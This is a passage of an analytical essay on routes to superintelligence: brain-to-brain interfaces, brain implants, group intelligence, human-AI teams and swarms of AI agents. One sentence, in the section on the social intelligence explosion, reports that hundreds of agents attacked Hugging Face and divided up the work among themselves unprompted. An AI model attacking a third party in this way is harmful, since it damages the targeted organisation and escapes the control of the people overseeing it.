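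The most serious difficulty for radiotelepathy is that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas as it grows, whereas computers can exchange files because engineers agreed on formats. Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, made the same objection to Dyson soon after he published his answer. Even if one person has a neuron that responds to the sight of Freeman Dyson, nobody has shown that other people have one in the same place, or that it will still respond to him next week. The activity that makes one person think of Dyson might remind another of the taste of a biscuit.

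The blog added that a foreign signal might do more damage than random noise. A sentence is still readable with a few lines drawn through it, but almost illegible with another sentence written on top. The author thought it would be safer to feed signals in at an early stage of the senses, where the receiver would experience them as something like an external voice or image, but the result would then be similar in kind to a video phone.

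One reader of the blog pointed out that brain activity is similar enough between people for pattern-recognition software to identify what someone is seeing or intending from a scan. Another expected users to calibrate the link. Two people would look at the same red object, and a technician would adjust the equipment until the sender's red produced red for the receiver. The author accepted that some experiences might come through much the same, while others would be distorted.

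Calibration would work best for things that both people can look at or point to, such as red objects, but they could share those by exchanging photographs. It is much less clear how to calibrate a half-formed idea for a proof, because the receiver has never had the idea and has nothing to compare it with. Yet a superintelligent group would most need to share thoughts of this kind.

The brain might learn the code without a technician. Infants learn to interpret signals from their eyes and ears, and an adult with a permanent link might gradually learn to interpret signals from another brain. Bostrom asked what such a link would add, since if the brain can learn the meaning of an arbitrary pattern, engineers could display the pattern to the eye instead and avoid the surgery.

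His answer is convincing for data from a computer, but less so for a link between two brains that both adapt to it. One of the blog's readers compared such a link with the corpus callosum, the bundle of some 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. A screen would be a poor substitute for the corpus callosum, which shows that a dense enough connection can help two large masses of neurons work as one mind. Another reader predicted that linked brains would reshape themselves into a single mind with many bodies. Dyson's right to switch off would then be much harder to apply, because the individuals who held it might no longer exist.

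The two halves of a brain, though, develop together and start forming their connections before birth. That is why Vinge turned to embryos for a way to give the brain an entirely new channel. If people could learn a common neural code only by developing with the link in place, the first linked group would take about twenty years to grow up, and the designers of the next version would have to wait that long to see how well the first one worked.

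## Experiments that link brains or measure the intelligence of groups

Several laboratories have connected the brains of adult animals and people, but nobody has linked human brains in infancy. Other researchers have studied ordinary groups of people to find out whether some groups are more intelligent than others and whether software can help them think better.

### Linked rats and monkeys

In 2013 the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and his group at Duke University sent signals from one rat's brain to another's. Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues, in *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*, describe the procedure:

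1. A light showed the first rat, the encoder, which of two levers to press.
2. Electrodes recorded neurons in the part of its brain that controls movement, and a computer compared their activity with an average pattern recorded earlier.
3. The computer converted the difference into electrical pulses in the same part of a second rat's brain. More pulses meant one lever and fewer meant the other.
4. The second rat, the decoder, had only the pulses to go by. If it pressed the correct lever, it got water and the encoder got an extra reward.

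Encoders pressed the correct lever 96 percent of the time and decoders 64 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the researchers unplugged the stimulation cable, the decoders did no better than chance. In a second experiment, the encoder used its whiskers to feel whether an opening was wide or narrow, and the decoders were right 62 percent of the time. They did equally well when the encoder was in Brazil and the decoder was in North Carolina.

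A choice between two equally likely levers carries one bit of information if the decoder rat always chooses correctly, but only about 0.06 bits if it is correct 64 percent of the time. Even when the researchers supplied clean pulses, decoders were correct only about 79 percent of the time, which is about 0.25 bits, so information was lost both in reading the first rat's brain and in writing to the second's. The researchers had also trained the decoders to associate pulses with levers, so the second rat received a cue, as it might have from a buzzer, and did not share the first rat's experience.

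*A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Rats* (Cossins) reports that Nicolelis's group suggested linked brains could become an "organic computer", and that some scientists doubted this. Two years later the group tried to build one. In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues, 2015), the group gave four rats the same pattern of pulses at the same time, and a computer used the activity of their neurons to identify which of two patterns they had received. The computer was right 74 percent of the time with four rats and 61 percent with one.

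No rat received a signal from another rat's brain in this task, so the improvement came from the computer's pooling. If four rats each had a 61 percent chance of being right and voted independently, with a coin toss to settle ties, the vote would be right about 67 percent of the time. The computer also gave more weight to the most informative neurons, which may explain the rest of the improvement.

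Another of the 2015 tasks did pass signals between brains. The computer read a pattern from one rat, sent it to a second, then to a third, and then back to the first. The pattern survived all four steps 35 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when a single rat did all four and 6 percent by chance. A 35 percent success rate over four steps implies about 77 percent accuracy per step. At that rate, a message would survive ten steps only about 7 percent of the time, which is a serious problem for building a large network this way.

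The group also reported that three linked rats forecast the weather with 41 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent in sessions without the pulses. One rat received pulses for rising or falling temperature, and the other two received pulses for air pressure. The software combined temperature and pressure into a forecast of rain using a rule the researchers had written, so the rats only had to respond differently to two patterns of pulses.

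The monkey experiments produced more impressive teamwork, but without any brain-to-brain signal. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) recorded up to 783 neurons across several monkeys, who sat in separate rooms and watched a virtual arm on a screen. In the hardest version, three monkeys moved the arm through three-dimensional space, each controlling two of the dimensions. Their success rate rose from 20 percent in the first session to 78 percent in the eleventh.

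Each monkey already knew how to control a device with its brain, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to act together. They coordinated by watching the same screen, which doesn't require a connection between brains. People coordinate the same way when they edit a shared document.

### BrainNet and the speed of a human link

*A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) reported a link between two people that needed no surgery. Electrodes on the sender's scalp detected when the sender imagined a movement, and a magnetic coil over the receiver's head then stimulated the brain area that controls movement. The same University of Washington laboratory later extended the method to three people.

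*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which two senders and a receiver played a simplified version of Tetris. The receiver had to decide whether to rotate a falling block, but only the senders could see the gap it had to fill. Each sender answered by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, and scalp electrodes detected which rate was stronger in the visual part of the brain. A magnetic pulse then conveyed each answer to the receiver, who saw a flash for "rotate" and nothing for "do not rotate". After the receiver had chosen, also by looking at a light, the senders saw the result and could send a correction.

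Five trios played 16 trials each and got 81 percent right. In every trio, the software secretly forced one sender's message to be wrong in 10 of the 16 trials. The receivers gradually learned to rely on the other sender, although the flashes were their only evidence.

The published figures are enough to estimate how much information passed in a trial:

1. The reliable sender passed on about 0.34 bits per round and the unreliable one 0.05, or roughly 0.39 together.
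2. Each trial had two rounds, so it carried about 0.77 bits.
3. A round took at least 28 seconds. The senders' choice took 10 seconds, safety rules required 8 seconds between the two pulses, and the receiver's choice took another 10.
4. A trial therefore took at least 56 seconds, which gives about 0.014 bits per second.

Adding the senders' contributions gives only an approximate total, and Jiang and colleagues note that small samples can inflate such figures. But even a large error would leave speech far faster. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that languages convey about 39 bits per second, despite large differences in how fast people speak them. That is about 2,800 times as fast as BrainNet. Even if every flash had arrived perfectly, the trios would have exchanged four bits per trial, and speech would still have been more than 500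 times as fast.

The trios were also less accurate overall than their reliable senders, so the link did not make the group better than its best-informed member. This was partly by design, since the receiver depended on the senders and one of them was unreliable. People in the same room could also have communicated faster by speaking, since saying "rotate" takes less than a second.

Progress since then has been slow. A 2021 review, *Direct Communication Between Brains*, describes applications that pass only yes-or-no information. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) still uses BrainNet's arrangement as its example of linked brains. The BrainNet researchers suggested that better scanners and stimulation of other brain areas could allow more complex messages, including the meanings of words. Implants could also help because they record from inside the skull.

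### Brain implants in 2025 and 2026

Brain implants have improved much more than brain-to-brain links, but only at reading signals from the brain. The best-known is the N1, made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink. It is about the size of a coin and has over 1,000 electrodes on threads thinner than a hair, according to Fortune (2024). It reads activity from the brain area that controls movement, so a paralysed person can move a cursor by intending to move a hand.

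Neuralink had 12 users in September 2025 and 21 by late January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) and Human Progress. Seven of the 21 had surgery at one London hospital in the last three months of 2025. In November 2026 the company put the total at more than 30 and said it had US approval to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this doesn't mean that regulators have approved the implant itself.

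In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second for moving a cursor, in a post quoted by the news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). The company says an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10. Nobody has independently verified the record, and Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, cautions that laboratories measure speed with different tasks. Taken at face value, the reported speed is about 800 times that of BrainNet and a little under a third that of speech.

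The blog Conscious Entities argued against Dyson that a neuron may not respond to the same thing from one week to the next. Recorded signals do drift, so users have often had to recalibrate their implants. Neuralink also reported progress on this problem. The company said that after it trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, some users needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

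The most useful implants restore speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys control of the muscles, and has used one independently for two years. When he tries to speak, four small arrays of electrodes in his motor cortex pick up the brain activity, and software turns it into words. Neuralink is testing a similar system. One participant has used it to telephone his wife and give commands to an AI agent, though CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company hasn't published detailed figures on speed or accuracy.

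Each brain encodes ideas in its own way, but these devices avoid that problem by reading a person's attempt to say something in a language others already know. This greatly helps people who can't speak. But the devices can't transmit ideas faster than a person can put them into words, so a healthy user would gain little over talking.

In a 2024 interview (*Transcript for Elon Musk*, Lex Fridman Podcast), Musk predicted much higher speeds of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years. The speed would have to double about every two months to get from 11.32 bits per second to a million by the middle of 2029, but the October record was only 9 percent above the previous one.

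The gap to Dyson's radiotelepathy is larger still, since he wanted to read and control all 10^11 neurons in a brain. If each of the N1's thousand or so electrodes followed one neuron, the implant would cover about one neuron in a hundred million. Reaching all of them would take 26 or 27 doublings of the number of neurons recorded. At one doubling every two years, this would take about 53 years, within Dyson's deadline of 2100, but at one every five years it would take about 133. Engineers would also have to send signals back into the brain with the same precision, which the cursor and speech implants aren't designed to do.

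### The collective intelligence factor

People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 the organisational psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported in *Science* that groups have a similar factor. They gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, now called the c-factor, predicted performance across tasks.

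The members' own intelligence was only weakly related to the group's score. Groups did better when members took turns in conversation and were good at judging other people's feelings, and when more of them were women. If this is right, a manager could make a group more intelligent without finding cleverer people.

A 2014 follow-up, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found the factor again with new tasks. The factor explained 49 percent of the variation in scores among groups that met in person and 41 percent among groups that communicated only by text. Even modest correlations between tasks can produce percentages about this high. With five tasks, the first factor would explain about 20 percent of the variation if the tasks were completely unrelated, and 44 percent if their average correlation were just 0.3.

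In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson argued that the evidence for the factor was weak. One of their concerns was that some groups may not try. Suppose skill at one task doesn't help with another, and 90 percent of groups make an effort and average 10 points on each. The other 10 percent make little effort and average 4. If scores within each set of groups typically vary by 2 points, the difference in effort will produce a correlation of 0.45 between the two tasks across all the groups.

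In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues in effect replied with an analysis of 22 studies. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' individual skill did. The number of studies makes it harder to dismiss the factor as an accident of one set of tasks. However, several of the supporting papers share authors with the original paper, so independent tests are especially valuable.

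Those tests have been less encouraging. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined eight samples with 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the c-factor and performance on other tasks, which means the c-factor accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in groups' performance on those tasks. Most of the studies had not controlled for members' own intelligence, so part of that 7 percent may reflect how intelligent the individual members were.

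A later study, *High-performing teams*, found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women. Conscientious members did seem to help. The study also cites earlier research in which members' average intelligence correlated with group performance at 0.31, slightly higher than the correlation Rowe and colleagues found for the c-factor.

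Groups probably differ in general ability, but researchers don't yet know how to raise it reliably. The c-factor only ranks groups against one another, so a high score doesn't mean that a group can do anything its best member couldn't do alone.

### Why large groups can be right, and when they are not

A group can be more accurate than its members if it decides by majority vote. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. When each member is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

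But people read the same newspapers, learn from the same textbooks and fall for the same tricks. Suppose some questions mislead most people into giving the wrong answer. In the second row of the table, a fifth of the questions are misleading, and members are right 20 percent of the time on those and 70 percent on the rest. In the third row, two-fifths are misleading, and the figures are 30 and 80 percent. In every row, each member is right 60 percent of the time overall.

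| Kind of error | One person | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| A fifth of the questions mislead most people | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| Two-fifths of the questions mislead most people | 60% | 62% | 60% |

In the last case, adding a hundred people doesn't help. The large group is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so adding more voters only makes its mistakes more certain.

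In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, Rosenberg and Willcox (2023) showed 241 people a photograph of a jar of gumballs and asked how many it held. The average person was off by 55 percent. If their errors had been independent and as likely to be high as low, averaging all the guesses should have reduced the error to about 4 percent. The average of the guesses was off by 25 percent, so most of the remaining error was shared across the group.

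### Swarm systems

Voting can't remove a shared error, but conversation sometimes can, because one person who sees the mistake can explain it to the others. But conversation works badly in large groups, since only one person can usefully speak at a time. Louis Rosenberg's company, Unanimous AI, sells a platform called Thinkscape that addresses this by dividing a crowd into small chat groups. Language models carry points from one group to another, so a good argument can spread without everyone reading every message. The company calls this conversational swarm intelligence, after the way bees and other animals decide together.

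When the 241 people discussed the gumballs on Thinkscape, their joint estimate was off by 12 percent, about half the error of the plain average. We would expect this if discussion helped people notice a shared mistake. But the test used only one jar, and a group can get close to one number by luck.

Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, ran a longer test. Groups of 25 to 30 people used the platform to choose players for a fantasy football contest every week for 11 weeks. They did better than 66 percent of the people who chose players alone in a survey.

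*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024) reports that people working alone averaged 46 percent correct on an IQ test made up of visual patterns, while groups of about 35 on Thinkscape averaged 81 percent. That would put a group in the 97th percentile of test-takers, a gain equivalent to 28 IQ points over the individual average.

However, about three people in a hundred score that high without any help. A random group of 35 has roughly a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. The platform may therefore have done little more than help the group find and listen to its best member. That would still be valuable to a company or a ministry, since groups often ignore the person who knows the answer. But a group that works this way can't get far beyond the cleverest person it can recruit.

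The developer's staff led the gumball and football studies and had a commercial reason to hope for good results. The football paper also had one outside author, from Carnegie Mellon University. A more convincing test would come from researchers with no stake in the product. It would have the same people answer the same questions by vote, in an ordinary discussion and in a Thinkscape session. It would also compare each group with its best member as well as its average member.

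Researchers would learn little about superintelligence from even a clear win in such a test if clever individuals could already answer the questions. An IQ test can't distinguish a group slightly better than its best member from one a thousand times better, because both get full marks. Researchers would need to set problems that nobody has solved, such as open questions in mathematics, and measure how much faster a networked group makes progress than the same people do with email and meetings. The work would have to last months so that the members had time to learn from one another and divide up the problem. If the networked group's advantage kept growing as the group expanded from 30 people to 3,000, that would be real evidence for the network route to superintelligence.

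## Studies of people working with AI, and of groups of AI agents

The language models in Thinkscape carried arguments between groups of people. In other teams, the machine does part of the thinking, and researchers can compare the team with the person alone and with the machine alone. These teams are a separate stage on the way to superintelligence only while they outperform both, and in chess they mostly no longer do.

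### Human-computer chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a chess program. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments let people compete with any help they liked. Players called a team of people and programs a centaur. Two American amateurs expert at using chess software won the first tournament, surprising those who had expected a grandmaster to win.

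Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs, teams of humans and chess programs, consistently came first in tournaments, even though programs were already stronger than any human. The record is a little less clear, because one of the eight winning entries belonged to Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer. The organiser and player Nickel reports that the program Rybka came third in the second tournament without human help. The organisers then planned longer games so that people could contribute more.

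People could help a program without finding better moves than it did. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) describes how people noticed where two programs disagreed and had both search deeper there. They also decided when a program should stop searching, and prepared openings to trap a particular opponent's software.

The gain was modest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses Stockfish 4, a strong program from 2013, to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams account for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but slightly less than their share of the performances with the smallest average errors. This may be because about half of the computers' performances came from matches with longer time limits.

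By 2013, some players thought that people no longer added anything to chess programs in 90-minute games, though they still helped when each move could take a day. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program came first and the best centaur, a team of human and computer, came third. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now also chooses between rival programs, which was once the human's main job.

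At ordinary tournament speeds, pairing a person with a chess computer remained useful for roughly 15 years after a computer first beat the world champion. Licklider guessed that human-computer partnerships in general would also be useful for about 15 years. People may still help slightly in correspondence chess, mainly by choosing which openings to analyse, but a move there can take a day or more, and few employers would wait that long for a small improvement.

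Shoresh and Loewenstein built artificial centaurs to study how a team can use its members' different strengths. A program called Maia, trained to imitate strong amateurs, stood in for the human. Its partner was another program, Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. If the two programs agreed on a move, the team played it. If they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their two moves. The table shows how teams of roughly equal partners scored against a third program, counting a draw as half a win.

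| Player or manager | Share of points won |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team managed by a strong chess program, looking one step ahead | 48% |
| Team managed by the same program, at its best search depth | 50% |
| Team managed by a network trained on the results of the team's games | 54% |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that could simulate both partners and the opponent | 80% |

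With its deepest search, the strong program would have won 94 percent of the points playing alone, but it was a mediocre manager of Maia and Leela because it evaluated each move as if it, and not they, would play the rest of the game. The trained network had learned which partner did better in which positions.

The researchers then gave Maia much stronger partners. In the most unequal teams, neither the chess program nor the trained network could improve on the stronger partner's own score. The oracle still could, which shows that the weaker player sometimes had the better move, but no realistic manager could tell when. Similarly, people could keep having useful ideas long after machines surpass them overall, without anyone being able to pick those ideas out.

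### When a team does worse than its best member

Outside chess, most human-AI teams already do worse than their better member would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using standard deviations to compare results from different tests. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

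The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. One group of researchers found both results using the same AI accuracy and the same interface for two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
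| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The hotel task is hard for a team because people who are barely better than chance at it have to judge when the AI is wrong. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, they would disagree about 48 percent of the reviews, and the AI would be right in 69 percent of those disagreements. Someone who always deferred to the AI would match its accuracy, so to beat it, the person would have to pick the right side in more than 69 percent of disagreements. The team's actual score implies that people picked the right side about 60 percent of the time.

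Results also depended on the kind of task. Teams lost 0.27 when choosing between fixed options and gained 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image, though the gain is based on only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, the AI gave its view and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance, so the poor average is weak evidence of how well such teams could do.

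Two years later, the same researchers reviewed studies of generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Working with AI improved people's performance by 0.53. Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the team did 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. This gap is larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

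Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is only a correlation. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked just 30 at each stage. The review leaves out unpublished work, so it probably covers few of the newest models.

Both reviews leave out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where the case for teams might be strongest. For other tasks, they suggest that partnership stops being useful at different times, roughly when the AI becomes better than the person at each task. If AI improved faster, these periods of useful partnership would be shorter and end closer together.

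### Trials with developers and office workers

Programming is a large part of AI research, so trials with programmers are especially relevant to takeoff. METR (2026) describes two such trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

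METR started the second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, which would let them finish 22 percent more tasks. The interval runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

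METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had ruled out AI for.

Other changes make the two trials harder to compare. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some developers. People using several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. AI probably sped up these developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but the size of the increase is unclear from the second trial. Their reluctance to work without AI is further evidence of a benefit, though they may value convenience as well as speed.

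In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble real product-development problems and randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. Research staff without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed more balanced solutions.

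Because the AI partly replaced a human colleague, a company could keep the same staff and attempt more projects, or have one person do the work of two. The second choice raises output per person without making the company more capable.

### Why individual gains can disappear in a group

Even if everyone who uses AI works faster, their organisation may not. Suppose a software team has five people who write changes to a program and five who review them. Each person can handle two changes a week, so the team finishes ten. If AI makes writing five times as fast but doesn't help with reviewing, the team still finishes only ten.

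| Arrangement | Changes written per week | Changes the team can review per week | Changes finished per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI speeds up writing, and everyone keeps their job | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| AI speeds up writing, and most writers become reviewers | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| AI speeds up both writing and reviewing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the second row, every writer can truthfully report a fivefold gain, but the team finishes no more than before, and the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by 40 a week. If the changes written with AI were also harder to check, output would fall. The team does better once it moves writers to reviewing, but that takes time and training. Even if writing took no time and all ten people reviewed, they could finish only 20 changes a week.

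In the last row, AI learns to review as well as it writes, and output triples from 17 to 50, although the improvement in AI may be no larger than the one before. This matters for takeoff because groups that depend on people at one stage can improve slowly for years and then speed up sharply once people are no longer needed at that stage. Trials of individual tasks would not show either the slow period or the jump.

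OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between activity and output. According to Naam, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Some of the extra tokens may have gone into better experiments rather than more of them. But experiments also need chips, and people may still have to choose which experiments to run.

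### The social intelligence explosion

Some researchers expect people to remain part of the process anyway. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay published in *Science*, reject the picture of a single machine mind improving itself. Their argument has three steps:

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe keeping grain accounts did not need to grasp what the accounts did for the economy.
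2. Reasoning ability in AI also seems to be social. Models trained only to get right answers began to produce debates between different points of view in their own reasoning, and strengthening these debates made the models more accurate.
3. The next leap should therefore come from combining many minds. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, in constantly changing groups.

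They conclude that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. Courts work because everyone knows what a judge and a jury do, whoever fills the roles, and large groups of agents may need similar roles. They also propose that AI systems in one branch of government check those in another.

The second step is the best supported, but it weakens the case for including people. If one model can produce a useful debate by itself, a social form of intelligence doesn't need human members. People would remain important only if they contributed something the agents could not, and the studies of human-AI teams suggest that such contributions become rarer as AI improves.

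The first step also doesn't show that the change would be sudden. Language and writing took a very long time to transform human life. Evans and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for any major leap of this kind, a much broader sense than Good's, and say that one is already under way.

*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a blog reply from an admirer of Evans, points out that members of a group can make one another stupider as well as cleverer. The two effects may now roughly cancel out, in which case neither people nor agents trained on human knowledge would get much further. The blogger also distrusts analogies with human society, including his own, because developers may soon optimise agents until they are quite unlike people.

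Agents have learned to organise themselves, according to One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*. Its author, who teaches managers, had expected people to have a lasting role dividing up work among agents, and now thinks he was wrong. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They formed teams and divided up the work without being told to, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. People still decide what most agents work on, but that involves them far less than supervising each step.

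### How groups of agents scale

Groups of AI agents can exchange messages much faster than people, but they still run into some of the problems of human groups. Researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard tested this with a game in which each agent sees only part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. According to *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian news report from Mreža, groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses. Sixteen is unlikely to be the best number for other tasks, since a flag has only so many parts to see.

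Anthropic reported a less severe limit for its model Claude Opus 5.5. Going from one agent to ten helped much more than adding further agents. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents had mostly made the work faster.

Ord estimates how much speed they buy using λ, the exponent in the growth equation that measures how much extra researchers help. For groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, he puts it between 0.5 and 0.7, similar to economists' estimates for human teams. If the same exponent held for groups of any size, it would give these results:

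| λ | Speed-up from doubling the agents | Speed-up from 100 agents instead of one | Speed-up from 10,000 agents instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 25 times | 630 times |
| 1 (no wasted effort) | 2 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to solve a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Ord's values imply that one agent would have needed between one and six years, and a thousand agents 12 to 18 days. OpenAI hasn't run the problem with fewer agents to compare, because it would be so expensive. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He gave the group of agents less than a tenth of the credit for the result, and most of it to the underlying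 model.

Large groups of agents have also struggled to turn a lot of work into a finished product. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin), the coding-tool company Cursor describes having a swarm of agents build a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software. Cursor has a commercial interest in agents, so this admission is more credible than a claim of success would be.

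### Naam's case against swarms, and the replies

Naam argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume a far larger benefit from adding agents than these tests support. He cites a 2026 paper in which Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, which would require researchers to help one another more than they get in one another's way.

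Naam thinks the best evidence from larger teams shows that gains on harder problems are logarithmic or worse, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the last.

Gains this weak would prevent runaway self-improvement. For example, if one agent produced one unit of research, two agents two units, and four agents three units, with each further doubling adding one unit, a million agents would produce about 21 units. Doubling the number of agents again would add only 5 percent, so if the next doubling of software efficiency took 10 percent more research than the last, progress would slow down.

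But test scores probably don't measure research output in this way. A score out of 100 must level off as it nears the top, even if the agents keep getting more capable. A team that raises its score from 90 to 95 has halved its failures, which could matter a great deal in a long project that a single failure would ruin. Experiments on unsolved research problems that vary the number of agents and record the computing power used would provide better evidence.

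There is also some evidence that groups can do things a single agent can't. In a September 2026 paper, researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, compared teams of agents with single agents that had plenty of time and computing power. The teams scored higher on certain tests, and a team finished one task that no single agent did. These results contradict the view that groups only save time, but they rest on a few examples. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress along the way, which describes much of AI research.

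Agents may also become better at working together. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in groups. Ord's estimate of λ therefore describes agents at an early stage of learning to cooperate, and could rise.

Even if grouping agents only speeds up their work, that can lead to greater ability. A swarm can run more experiments without becoming cleverer itself, and the results can be used to build a cleverer model. A swarm of those models can then start the next round. Experiments still take time, and Brown doesn't expect a 100-fold speed-up in AI research soon, though he hasn't ruled out a threefold one. If software efficiency has recently doubled every 7.6 months, a threefold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about two and a half months.

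## Whether measured AI progress has come in jumps

If AI research sped up threefold, the scores of new models should eventually show it. But a score can also jump while the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right to complete it, and its mistakes are independent. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it completes the task 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it completes the task 60 percent of the time.

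The table extends the example to six models, each making half as many mistakes as the one before.

| Success on each step | Success on the ten-step task | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.4 steps |
| 80% | 11% | 3.1 steps |
| 90% | 35% | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 14 steps |
| 97.5% | 78% | 27 steps |
| 98.75% | 88% | 55 steps |

The three columns describe the same six models. In the first column, progress appears to slow down. In the second, the first model is useless, then the score climbs steeply and starts to level off. In the last, the value roughly doubles from one model to the next.

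A company that wants to hand the whole task to the model cares about the second column, where a rise from 11 to 60 percent would change what it could do with the model. The last column is more useful to a forecaster because it is the easiest to extrapolate.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

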